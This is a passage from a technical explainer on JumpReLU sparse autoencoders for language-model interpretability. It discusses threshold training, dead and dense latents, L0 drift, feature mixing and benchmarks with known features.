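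This doesn't necessarily contradict Lieberum and colleagues' finding that wide windows hurt sparse SAEs. The number of informative samples over a whole training run is the number of tokens times the bandwidth ε times the density. For a density of 0.01 on DeepMind's scale, 200 million tokens with a bandwidth of 0.036 give about 71,000 samples, and 8 billion tokens with a bandwidth of 0.001 give 80,000. A wide window may be the right choice for a short run, but this is a guess, because none of these studies varied bandwidth and training length together.

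The same arithmetic shows why the scale of the activations matters so much. If ε stays at 0.001 but the activations are 50 times as long, the pre-activations spread over a range 50 times as wide and their density falls by the same factor. The latent that got a sample every 24 batches now gets one every 1,200. Rajamanoharan and colleagues say that, once they normalise the activations, their default settings transfer "quite reliably" to other models, sites and layers. They report this from practice and publish no figures for it, although they trained many SAEs. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* also reported that rescaling the activations restored stable training.

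### The starting threshold

A threshold that starts where a latent has no pre-activations gets no gradient. Starting close to zero usually avoids this, because overlapping features give most latents many small positive pre-activations. But the threshold may then have to rise a long way.

The most detailed figures on starting values come from *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026), which describes a related design where one latent can represent two opposite features, such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low". The latent's activation is positive when its gate's pre-activation is above one learned threshold and negative when it is below another. The researchers trained these SAEs on an MLP output of Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, and compared them at an L0 of 64.

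| Starting threshold | Variance explained | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 71.5% | 26.9% |
| 0.01 | 73.3% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 74.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 74.3% | 4.4% |
| 1.0 | 74.4% | 7.8% |

Thresholds that started near zero gave the worst reconstruction and by far the most dead latents. Raising the starting threshold above 0.1 barely changed reconstruction, but dead latents became more common again. The researchers therefore recommend starting between 0.1 and 1.

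This sweep shows that learned thresholds can end up in different places depending on where they start, even after hundreds of thousands of steps. It doesn't measure how sensitive an ordinary JumpReLU SAE is to the starting threshold, because Wieciech and colleagues' sparsity penalty depends on how far a pre-activation is above the threshold. Every token that opens the gate therefore gives the threshold an ordinary gradient, whether or not its pre-activation falls within a window around the threshold. DeepMind's JumpReLU SAEs also started with thresholds of 0.001 and had few dead latents.

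### Latents that can't recover

A latent dies when its threshold rises above all of its pre-activations. Once the threshold is more than half the bandwidth above the highest pre-activation, no token falls in the window around it, so the threshold gets no gradient. The latent's encoder and decoder directions get none either, because they receive gradients only when the latent is active. The latent can become active again only if something else changes its pre-activations, such as a shift in the decoder bias that the encoder subtracts from its input.

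With a bandwidth of 0.001, a latent gets no gradient once its largest pre-activation is more than 0.0005 below the threshold. A bandwidth of 0.036 extends that distance to 0.018, which is another reason to use a wide bandwidth when latents are dying.

How often latents die varies widely. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' comparison on Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs consistently had few dead latents, even without resampling. *SynthSAEBench* also reports few. The JumpReLU transcoder on Qwen3-8B-Base had far more, but no single cause stands out because it differed from these SAEs in architecture, loss and many other ways.

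The best argument for raising λ gradually is that latents have died when L0 fell too quickly. A slow rise gives the encoder time to learn useful directions before the sparsity penalty reaches full strength. Most published recipes include such a warm-up, lasting anywhere from 10,000 steps to the whole of training, but none of the studies described here trained the same JumpReLU SAE with and without one. *SynthSAEBench* used no warm-up for JumpReLU, starting λ at 1 and adjusting it from the first step, and still had few dead latents. Its standard SAEs avoided dead latents as long as the L1 penalty rose gradually. The evidence that a warm-up helps learned thresholds is therefore mostly practitioners' experience.

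Auxiliary losses have slightly better support. Anthropic published no comparison with and without its pre-activation loss, but Wieciech and colleagues removed the auxiliary loss from their own design. Their SAEs then kept only about two latents active per token whatever the value of λ, and 98% of latents were dead. However, the loss they removed was the Gated SAE's auxiliary task. A JumpReLU SAE has no separate gate to train, so this is only weak evidence about whether it needs an auxiliary loss.

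### A collapse that started with the thresholds

Wieciech and colleagues also documented an unusually clear case of thresholds ruining a training run. They trained their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through SmolLM3-3B and kept the thresholds fixed for the first 80,000 of 450,000 steps. The SAEs with 32,768 latents trained well while the thresholds were fixed. But at an L0 of 64, the finished SAEs explained essentially none of the variance, while every other kind of SAE at that site explained at least 99%.

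The researchers checked the training records to find when each run went wrong. In the reported runs, the reconstruction error began its lasting rise a median of eight steps after they released the thresholds. They then trained twelve new SAEs to test possible causes. All twelve collapsed, whether the thresholds were kept fixed for 0, 40,000 or 80,000 steps, and a smaller weight on the auxiliary loss didn't prevent it.

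Resetting thresholds did help. The training software periodically gave dead latents new directions but left their old thresholds in place. When it also reset those thresholds to their starting value, no run collapsed. All 48 full-length runs with resets were stable, though they had half as many latents. Four of 16 shorter runs at full width still degraded somewhat.

Resetting the threshold makes sense because the old one was learned for a different direction. The new direction has different pre-activations, so the old threshold may switch the feature off on almost all inputs or let through a lot of noise.

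Among runs without resets, a higher starting threshold generally made collapse more likely. At full width, 6 of 16 runs starting at 0.1 collapsed, as did 21 of 24 at 0.3, 17 of 24 at 0.5 and 8 of 8 at 1. For this site the researchers recommend a small starting threshold with resets, the opposite of what their sweep on Pythia-1B suggested. Either recommendation would need testing at a new site.

The other five sites in the study were stable without resets. Wieciech and colleagues attribute the difference to this site having the widest range of activation sizes. Gated SAEs, whose two biases amount to a learned threshold, were stable at this site in all 24 runs, so a learned threshold alone isn't enough to cause the collapse.

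### Why L0 misses its target

A target-L0 loss sounds as though it should deliver the requested sparsity, but it has a built-in tendency to overshoot. The penalty λ(L0/L* − 1)², where L* is the target, costs nothing at the target itself. Its pressure against one more active latent is

2λ(L0/L* − 1)/L*

If one more latent would reduce the squared error by b, training settles where this pressure equals b:

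L0 = L* (1 + b L*/(2λ))

As long as extra latents improve reconstruction, b is positive and L0 ends above the target. With L* = 64 and λ = 1, a benefit of 0.001 per latent gives an L0 of 66, and a benefit of 0.01 gives 84. The first case resembles Rajamanoharan and colleagues' result on Gemma 2 9B, where L0 ended near its target. The transcoder on Qwen3-8B-Base looks more like the second case, since its L0 stalled at 452 with a target of 360.

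A larger λ shrinks the gap but risks killing latents. *SynthSAEBench* instead uses a controller to adjust λ during training. The controller raises λ by up to 0.03% per step while a running average of L0 is above the target, and lowers it at the same rate while the average is below the target. When L0 is already moving towards the target, the adjustments are a hundred times smaller, to avoid overshooting. Training can't settle at the wrong L0, because λ would still be changing. *SynthSAEBench* uses the controller to train different kinds of SAE at closely matched L0 values, but only demonstrates this on artificial data.

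### Adding noise before the threshold

*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* provides the most systematic measurements of L0 drift. In a variational SAE, the encoder gives each latent a mean and a variance, and training adds random noise of that variance to the pre-activation. Proponents of this design hoped the noise would blur small distinctions and so lead the SAE to learn more general features. The noise is added before the SAE selects which latents fire, so it can change the selection as well as the activations.

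The researchers trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on the residual stream of GELU-1L, using TopK and BatchTopK with K = 256 and JumpReLU with a target L0 of 256. They varied the starting noise level and trained most settings with 13 random seeds. To measure how stable the selection of latents was, they ran each token through the trained encoder twice with fresh noise, then divided the number of latents active in both runs by the number active in at least one. This overlap would be 0.067 for two random sets of 256 latents.

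| Starting noise | JumpReLU L0 | JumpReLU variance explained | JumpReLU overlap | TopK variance explained | TopK overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.607 | 122 | 34% | 0.26 | 25% | 0.08 |
| 0.368 | 203 | 47% | 0.32 | 35% | 0.09 |
| 0.223 | 331 | 63% | 0.55 | 47% | 0.11 |
| 0.174 | 319 | 68% | 0.72 | not run | not run |
| 0.135 | 268 | 71% | 0.72 | 61% | 0.17 |
| 0.082 | 269 | 77% | 0.72 | 72% | 0.26 |
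| 0.050 | 270 | 78% | 0.71 | 75% | 0.29 |
| None | 270 | 92% | not applicable | 90% | not applicable |

JumpReLU's L0 fell far below its target at the two noisiest settings but was about 30% above it at the third noisiest. With little or no noise, it stayed around 270, about 5% over, as expected from the overshoot described above. TopK and BatchTopK can't miss their sparsity targets because K sets their sparsity directly.

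The paper's explanation for the low values, that noise pushes pre-activations below their thresholds, seems incomplete. The same noise must also push inactive latents above theirs, and at an L0 of 256 there are seven inactive latents for every active one. This may be why L0 rose at moderate noise, which the paper doesn't explain.

TopK fails differently because the gap between the weakest latent it keeps and the strongest one it drops is typically about 0.0001. Even the smallest noise in the experiment is 0.05, so noise reshuffles the selection on every pass. BatchTopK did no better, with overlaps between 0.08 and 0.21. JumpReLU's selection was much more stable because each latent has its own threshold, and noise mainly affects latents near their thresholds. JumpReLU also explained more variance than TopK at every noise level tested on both, even though it had fewer than half as many active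 latents at the highest of those levels.

Across all ten JumpReLU settings, those with a more stable selection also reconstructed better, with a correlation of 0.96. But both could depend on L0, so the researchers looked only at the seven settings with an L0 between 240 and 320. Among these, the variance explained rose from 68% to 78% as the noise fell, while the overlap stayed between 0.71 and 0.72, and the correlation was −0.55. They conclude that, at matched sparsity, JumpReLU's reconstruction does not track how stable its selection is. They think noise breaks the learned threshold's control of its sparsity.

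The important result is that reconstruction could change so much while the overlap hardly varied. Because the overlap varied so little, the negative correlation means little. The experiment also used one small model and one layer, and each SAE trained on only about 10 million tokens, so the thresholds had little time to adapt. Ordinary JumpReLU SAEs have no added noise, so for them the experiment is a stress test. It shows that L0 can change a lot when the pre-activations change and the thresholds don't adjust enough.

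### Do different seeds give different thresholds?

In the noise experiment, the random seed affected L0 much less than the noise did. The standard deviation of L0 across seeds was at most 5.9 at any setting, so the drift to 122 or 331 was reproducible. *SynthSAEBench* trained five seeds at each L0, and for most kinds of SAE the differences between seeds were too small to see on its plots.

Seeds matter far more once training has become unstable. At the site where Wieciech and colleagues' SAEs collapsed, all three seeds explained 99.7% of the variance with the weakest penalty. With a penalty four times as strong, one seed explained 83%, while the other two did worse than always outputting the average activation. L0 was similar across these three runs (75, 72 and 68), so checking sparsity alone would not have revealed the failures.

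Two SAEs can also have similar scores but learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. TopK has no learned thresholds, so they can't be the main source of this variation. Any hard selection may make an SAE more dependent on its starting point, in which case JumpReLU would have the same weakness as TopK.

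### Does a threshold still fit on other text?

A trained threshold is fixed, but the best threshold depends on the text. Suppose four in five tokens exactly at a latent's threshold contain the feature and the rest are noise. With an orthonormal dictionary, firing lowers the squared error by θ² on a token that contains the feature and raises it by θ² on a noise token, so on average it lowers the error by 0.6θ². In text where the feature is a tenth as common but the noise is the same, only two in seven tokens at the threshold contain the feature, and firing raises the error by 0.43θ² on average. This text therefore needs a higher threshold than the trained one.

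A change in scale causes a different error. If another model's activations are all 10% smaller, pre-activations shrink roughly in proportion, so a latent with a threshold of 5 misses its feature whenever the pre-activation would have been between 5 and about 5.6. A TopK SAE would be largely unaffected because it only compares latents with each other.

Measurements from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope suggest that moderate shifts do limited harm, whether from a base model to its chat version or from short passages to long documents. Multilingual text reduced the performance of Gemma Scope's SAEs more.

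These measurements describe whole SAEs. When an SAE does worse on new text, its dictionary may lack the right directions, its encoder may measure them badly, or its thresholds may be in the wrong place. Freezing the encoder and decoder and retraining only the thresholds on the new text would show how much of the decline comes from the thresholds. This would take little compute because each latent has only one threshold to adjust.

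## Why do some JumpReLU latents fire on a large share of tokens?

A few latents in a typical JumpReLU SAE fire on more than 10% of tokens. Researchers call these high-frequency or dense latents and disagree about whether to remove them.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran their Gemma 2 9B residual-stream SAEs on 10,000 passages of 1,024 tokens and counted the latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs consistently had more of these latents than Gated SAEs, and JumpReLU had about as many as TopK or fewer. These latents made up close to 0% of all latents in the sparsest SAEs and less than 0.06% even in the densest, which is fewer than 80 out of about 131,000.

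About as many latents fired on more than 1% of tokens in Gated SAEs as in JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more did when L0 was high. Gated SAEs had fewer latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens, so the extra ones must have fired on between 1% and 10%, which gives the Gated histogram a shoulder in that range.

A small number of dense latents can still make up much of what a person sees active on each token, because L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies. If 78 latents each fire on 20% of tokens, they contribute an average of 15.6 active latents per token, which is more than 15% of the total in these SAEs because all of them had an L0 below 100. The dense latents also tended to be harder to interpret, though less so in sparser SAEs.

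### What the penalty ignores

Averaged over a batch, the L0 penalty is

λ Σ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of tokens on which latent i fires. Smith and colleagues point out that this depends only on the total. One latent that fires on half of all tokens costs the same as 500 latents that each fire on 0.1%. A TopK SAE has the same indifference, because K fixes the total and nothing else.

This doesn't explain why Gated SAEs have fewer dense latents, since an L1 penalty is also unaffected by how the firing is divided between latents. Gated SAEs probably have fewer because L1 depends on the size of each activation.

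This example uses an orthonormal dictionary and the penalties from the first section, λ = 0.04 for L0 and λ = 0.4 for L1. A broad latent has a strength of 2 on half of all tokens, and a narrow one has a strength of 0.5 on 1% of tokens. Under L0, each firing adds a penalty of 0.04 for either latent, but it reduces the squared error by 4 for the broad latent and only 0.25 for the narrow one. Under L1, each firing adds a penalty of 0.72 for the broad latent and 0.12 for the narrow one.

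Under L0, the broad latent removes 800 times as much error as the narrow one, averaged over all tokens. *SynthSAEBench* similarly notes that very frequent features dominate the reconstruction loss.

The broad latent still fires under the L1 penalty, because firing lowers the loss from 4 to 0.76. But the penalty grows with the activation, so it favours any substitute with a smaller total activation. Suppose two broad latents, A and B, are perpendicular, and a token contains 2.3 of A's direction and 1.7 of B's. The SAE could use both latents, or a narrower latent that points halfway between them and fires only when both directions are present in similar amounts.

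| Penalty | Latents used | Squared error | Penalty paid | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (λ = 0.04) | A and B | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| L0 (λ = 0.04) | The narrower latent | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| L1 (λ = 0.4) | A and B | 0.08 | 1.44 | 1.52 |
| L1 (λ = 0.4) | The narrower latent | 0.22 | 1.05 | 1.27 |

An L0 penalty favours the two broad latents, while an L1 penalty favours the narrower one. Replacing two broad latents with several narrower ones would leave fewer latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens and more that fire on 1% to 10%. Gated SAEs, whose gates are trained with an L1 penalty, show this pattern.

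If the token contained almost equal amounts of A and B, the L0 penalty would also favor the narrower latent. A more direct test of this explanation would be to train JumpReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty and count their dense latents.

### A penalty on frequency

In their March 2025 post on negative results for SAEs, Smith and colleagues tried to remove dense latents by adding a term that grows with the square of each latent's firing frequency. In its simplest form, the penalty is

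λ Σ (pᵢ + pᵢ²/p₀)

The first term is the ordinary L0 penalty, and the constant p₀ is the firing frequency at which the two terms are equal. If p₀ = 0.1, the second term adds 1% to the penalty on a latent that fires on 0.1% of tokens. It doubles the penalty on a latent that fires on 10% of tokens and multiplies it by six on one that fires on 50%.

They kept the first term because a purely squared penalty is too weak on rare latents. For a fixed average frequency, minimising the squared frequencies means minimising their variance, so all the frequencies would bunch around the average and the SAE would lose its rare latents as well as its dense ones.

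In the example above, the new penalty reverses the L0 result. If A and B each fire on half of all tokens, one more firing of either adds λ(1 + 2 × 0.5/0.1), or 0.44, to the penalty, so using both adds 0.88. If the narrower latent fires on 5% of tokens, using it adds 0.08 in penalty and 0.18 in error, for a total of 0.26.

The researchers tested the penalty on SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained from scratch on chat data at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The penalty largely eliminated the dense latents without noticeably changing the rest of the frequency histogram. At a given L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary penalty but still compared favourably with TopK and Gated SAEs.

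This result bears on a guess in *Jumping Ahead*. Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that a modified loss could remove dense latents, but suspected that removing them might push JumpReLU's sparsity–fidelity frontier back towards that of Gated SAEs. Gated SAEs might already be close to the best that any SAE can do without dense latents.

The frontier did move in that direction, but JumpReLU SAEs without dense latents still reconstructed better than Gated ones, so dense latents can explain only part of JumpReLU's lead. The evidence comes from one layer of one model, and the post shows the gap only as plotted curves.

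### Did the latents become easier to interpret?

Smith and colleagues scored interpretability with an automated test much like the earlier one with Gemini Flash. A plain average of these scores gives every latent the same weight, however often it fires. They describe an extreme case where nearly all of an SAE's latents detect specific pairs of adjacent tokens, while a small group of uninterpretable latents does the reconstruction. This SAE would get an excellent average score even though it explains very little. They therefore also weighted each latent's score by its firing frequency, which gives the expected score of a latent encountered in ordinary text.

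The unweighted averages showed no clear pattern, though Gated and TopK SAEs did slightly better than either kind of JumpReLU SAE. With frequency weighting, JumpReLU SAEs trained with the new penalty tended to score better than those trained with the ordinary one, while Gated SAEs seemed to be best at low L0. Weighted scores fell as L0 rose, except that for SAEs with the new penalty they began to rise again beyond a certain L0. The researchers had no good explanation for this rise.

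They were unsure whether the new penalty was an improvement. They hadn't tested it on tasks such as steering or probing, and it might split each dense latent into several rarer latents that are just as hard to interpret. They note that the same could be happening in Gated SAEs, and such splitting would produce the shoulder between 1% and 10%.

The weighted scores are mild evidence against pure splitting. If a latent that fires on 20% of tokens splits into ten that each fire on 2% and have the same score, their combined weight is unchanged, so the weighted average is too. An improvement means some of the firing moved to latents with higher scores. The unchanged histogram is weaker evidence about splitting, because a few hundred extra latents would be hard to see among 131,000.

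### Artefacts or real signals?

A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the post that introduced the penalty, asked how anyone could know dense latents didn't represent something real. A language model might use a few directions on nearly every token. Latents for these directions would fire often and look uninterpretable at first glance, and breaking them up would make the SAE match the model's own features less closely, even if interpretability scores improved.

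The commenter also called the penalty ad hoc because it came with no explanation of why the spread of frequencies should matter. One of the researchers replied that ad hoc training methods often work well, provided the evaluation measures what people care about. The commenter agreed but doubted that automated interpretability scores do this. The researchers accepted that harmful splitting was plausible and said they had shared the penalty as a proof of concept.

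Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents come from the training method or from the activations. They trained a TopK SAE at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, found the subspace spanned by its dense latents, and deleted that subspace from the activations. A new SAE trained on what was left learned almost no dense latents. Deleting the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents had no such effect. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

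This is good evidence that dense latents depend on something in the activations, but it doesn't show that each one represents a single signal. If the original SAE had blended several sparse features into one dense latent, deleting that latent's direction would have removed part of those features, and the result could have been the same.

Most latents that fired on more than 30% of tokens had a partner with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. This held for JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and for GPT-2 as well as Gemma 2 2B. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If that quantity is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and both latents have a threshold of 0.2, each will fire on about 42% of tokens. We should therefore expect latents that represent a real signal of this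 kind to fire often.

Sun and colleagues then looked for what the dense latents in Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs represent, and identified six kinds.

| Kind | What the latents track | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | A rank correlation stronger than 0.4 in either direction |
| Context-binding | The main idea in the current passage | Steering the model along these directions changes the topic it writes about |
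| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the next token | Removing some of them changes how certain the model's predictions are |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens a latent most promotes, or most suppresses, share a first letter |
| Meaningful-word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Word type predicts firing with an AUC of about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance |
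| PCA | The direction in which activations vary most | One opposite pair reconstructs most of it |

Position in the sentence is a likely dense signal, because predicting the next full stop always requires a rough estimate of it. Nullspace latents made up 40% of the dense latents at layer 25. One pair of opposite latents among them closely tracked the entropy, or uncertainty, of the model's predictions. Removing the pair's direction lowered the entropy, but by much less when the researchers froze the number the model divides by to normalise its activations. The model therefore seems to use this direction to adjust its confidence through the normalisation step.

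Some dense latents may look meaningless because they are context-binding, which means they track different things in different texts. A single explanation for all texts would miss what they do. For example, one opposite pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test this, the researchers steered the model towards one latent or the other and asked a language model to judge which latent's examples the new text resembled. For the 11 pairs that responded best, the judge was undecided in only 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53–80% when they came from other texts.

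Sun and colleagues say their findings challenge attempts to remove dense latents with ad hoc penalties, citing the March 2025 work. Rajamanoharan, who helped develop the penalty in that work, is one of their co-authors. But Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some of the rest are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Their interpretations also come mostly from one model, with one dictionary size and one sparsity level per layer.

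Both sides may be partly right. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs trained from different random seeds find the same dense subspace but different individual latents within it. If two dense signals are present on nearly every token, an SAE can reconstruct them equally well from many pairs of directions in the same plane, most of which mix the two signals. The subspace can therefore be real even if a particular latent in it has no clear meaning. This makes an uninterpretable dense latent weak evidence that the model doesn't use what the latent represents.

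Google DeepMind nevertheless used a frequency penalty throughout Gemma Scope 2 and reports that it prevented dense latents from forming. Any dense signals in those models must be spread over rarer latents or left in the reconstruction error. Researchers could check which by training an SAE without the penalty on the same activations, finding its dense subspace, and measuring how much of that subspace the published SAE reconstructs.

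## Does a separate threshold help find the right features?

Most of the evidence for Gated and JumpReLU SAEs is about reconstruction, but an SAE can reconstruct an activation accurately from directions that the language model doesn't use. Even the rescale-and-shift test, which suggested that Gated SAEs learn better directions, only showed that those directions reconstruct activations better.

Nobody has a list of a real language model's features to check an SAE against, so researchers use indirect scores instead. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* trained SAEs, including JumpReLU ones, while keeping their encoder or decoder directions at or near random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts. Although "near" was fairly loose,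 allowing a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, scores this close can't show whether an SAE has found the right features.

Researchers therefore also use toy models. They add up known directions to make artificial activations, train an SAE on them, and compare its decoder directions with the known ones.

### When L0 is too low

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso start with five perpendicular features, each present in 40% of samples, so two are active on average. Feature 0 tends to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions perfectly.

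They then started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of feature 0's direction. When feature 0 instead tended to be absent if the others were present, this component was negative. When feature 0 was uncorrelated with the others, their latents didn't mix in its direction.

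A smaller example shows why mixing helps. Suppose features A and B are perpendicular and always have a strength of 1, but the SAE can use only one latent per token. It can either have one latent for each feature or turn A's latent to point halfway between A and B.

| Token contains | Share of tokens | Squared error, separate latents | Squared error, A's latent mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 40% | 0 | 0.5 |
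| A and B | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| B alone | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Average over all tokens | | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The mixed latent halves the error but no longer represents either feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low to cover all the active features, some small change away from the correct dictionary always lowers the error.

Their proof assumes an SAE without biases and predicts only positive mixing, so it doesn't explain the negative amounts. The decoder bias probably explains them. It adds the average amount of feature 0 to every reconstruction, so a latent whose feature rarely occurs with feature 0 can reduce the error by subtracting some of it.

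The same thing happened in a larger toy model with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. On a sparsity–fidelity plot, the SAE with the true features would therefore look worse than the flawed, trained one. This makes reconstruction at low L0 weaker evidence for any architecture, including Gated and JumpReLU, though it doesn't show that their gains come from mixing.

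Setting L0 too high did less damage than setting it too low. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, whereas at 5 every latent was affected. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training still learned the right features, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 never fully recovered. This is a good reason to approach the target L0 from above, as JumpReLU recipes usually do by starting with low thresholds and raising λ gradually.

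### Does JumpReLU avoid the problem?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained JumpReLU SAEs on the 50-feature model, using Anthropic's recipe. The results followed broadly the same pattern, but L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of λ.

The orthonormal case from the first section suggests why. There, a latent fires when the square of its feature's strength exceeds λ. If every feature has a strength of at least 1 whenever it is present, any λ below 1 leaves the same features active. In BatchTopK, a wrong K makes too many or too few latents fire, because the SAE must use K latents on average whatever the data. Features in a language model may vary more in strength, so L0 would change more steadily with λ.

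On Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs both did poorly on sparse probing at low L0, but JumpReLU did much better at high L0. The researchers partly credit JumpReLU's separate thresholds. This is plausible, but the two SAEs also had different losses, and Anthropic's recipe passes gradients through the jump to the encoder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the thresholds.

### Choosing L0 without knowing the features

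*Sparse but Wrong* proposes detecting mixing from the decoder alone, using c_dec, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. If two latents for perpendicular features each take on 0.3 of a third feature's direction, their similarity rises from 0 to 0.09. When many latents mix in the same features, the average rises too.

In the toy models, c_dec was lowest at or near the true L0. To use it on a language model, researchers train SAEs at a range of L0 values and look for the point just before c_dec rises sharply at the low end. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, that point was at an L0 of around 200, where sparse probing also worked best. Most of the open SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked had an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

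They acknowledge that c_dec is nearly flat over a wide range of L0 on some layers, so it is better at ruling out an L0 that is too low than at finding the best one. Using it also requires training a series of SAEs. A method that adjusts L0 automatically during training worked very well on toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

### Larger tests with known features

The same two researchers built *SynthSAEBench*, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are correlated, and some can occur only when a broader one does, as "dog" implies "animal". The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because an SAE for a real model probably has fewer latents than the model has features.

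The benchmark treats each latent as a detector for the feature it matches best and scores it by F1, which is high only if the latent rarely fires by mistake and rarely misses its feature. JumpReLU and BatchTopK had nearly identical F1 scores at L0 values of 20 and 25, so giving each latent its own threshold did not visibly improve F1 over using a shared one. Matryoshka SAEs had the highest F1, about 0.88, despite reconstructing poorly.

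Logistic regression, a linear classifier trained on the true labels, reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. It detects a feature with one direction and one cutoff, as a JumpReLU latent does. One latent per feature could therefore detect nearly all of these features well, but SAE training doesn't find the right directions and cutoffs.

When the researchers made feature strengths vary more, standard SAEs, which use an L1 penalty, matched the true directions better than any other architecture did. This suggests that the penalty doesn't always make the dictionary's directions worse, even though it shrinks feature strengths below their true values.

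*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses a harsher test, with 3,200 features in only 100 dimensions. In the simpler version, every feature is equally common and the target L0 matches the true value of 20. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43%, still far more than the other three.

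The researchers attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on active latents in every sample, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. Learned thresholds can't be the main cause of the failures, because BatchTopK failed too. JumpReLU and BatchTopK both let the number of active latents vary between samples, which is usually considered an advantage.

The crowding may explain why the two benchmarks give such different results for JumpReLU. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, random overlaps add noise to a latent's pre-activation, and the standard deviation of that noise is almost half a typical feature's strength. If a latent's threshold were set at that typical strength, it would produce more than five false positives for every correct detection, even if its direction were exactly right. In *SynthSAEBench*, the noise is only about a fifth of a feature's strength. We don't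 know which noise level is closer to that of a real language model.

None of these tests included Gated SAEs.

### What a single cut can separate

A JumpReLU latent fires when

w · x + b > θ

where w is its encoder direction and b its encoder bias. The activations that satisfy this lie on one side of a flat boundary, in a region called a half-space. A ReLU latent also fires on a half-space. A separate threshold lets the latent return the right size without moving the boundary, but the boundary is still flat. The same is true of a Gated SAE with tied weights.

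Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that every activation function builds in an assumption like this about how a model arranges its concepts. For ReLU and JumpReLU, the assumption is that one flat boundary can separate a concept from all the others. Whether a TopK latent fires depends on the values of the other latents, so the regions where TopK latents fire have more flexible shapes, but TopK builds in the assumption that every concept needs the same number of latents.

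A single threshold along one direction cannot isolate a concept that lies between two others. Suppose "cool", "warm" and "hot" have strengths of 1, 2 and 3 along that direction. A latent with a threshold of 1.5 fires on both "warm" and "hot", and one with a threshold of 2.5 fires only on "hot".

Hindupur and colleagues tested SAEs on clusters of points in two dimensions, with each cluster representing a concept. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had latents with an F1 of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but their F1 never exceeded 0.5 for a cluster that no line could separate. TopK SAEs did somewhat poorly on both.

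Another experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, each spanning from 6 to 126 dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used more latents for clusters that spanned more dimensions. TopK SAEs used the same number for every cluster, and explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when K was larger than the number of dimensions it spanned.

The researchers also designed an SAE, SpaDE, to handle both problems. It measures the distance from an input activation to a set of learned points and activates the latents for the nearest points, with latent values that sum to one. SpaDE had a perfect F1 score on both kinds of cluster in the two-dimensional test. It also had the most specialised latents for parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, and for ten classes of photograph in the image model DINOv2.

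These results show that the half-space assumption can matter, but the choice of tests gives SpaDE an advantage. Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE around the two properties they tested, and the concepts in their tests are mutually exclusive, as when a photograph belongs to only one class. SAEs are meant for features that occur together and add up. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) makes a related distinction between treating concepts as directions, which an SAE can add in any amounts, and as points, which it can only average.

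A flat cut can sometimes work on a curved arrangement, too. Some language models represent the days of the week around a circle. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, a latent that points at Monday with a threshold of 0.8 fires only on Monday. The separate threshold helps here because a JumpReLU returns Monday's full strength of 1, while a ReLU with the same cutoff returns only 0.2 unless it is rescaled.

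### Is the encoder too powerful?

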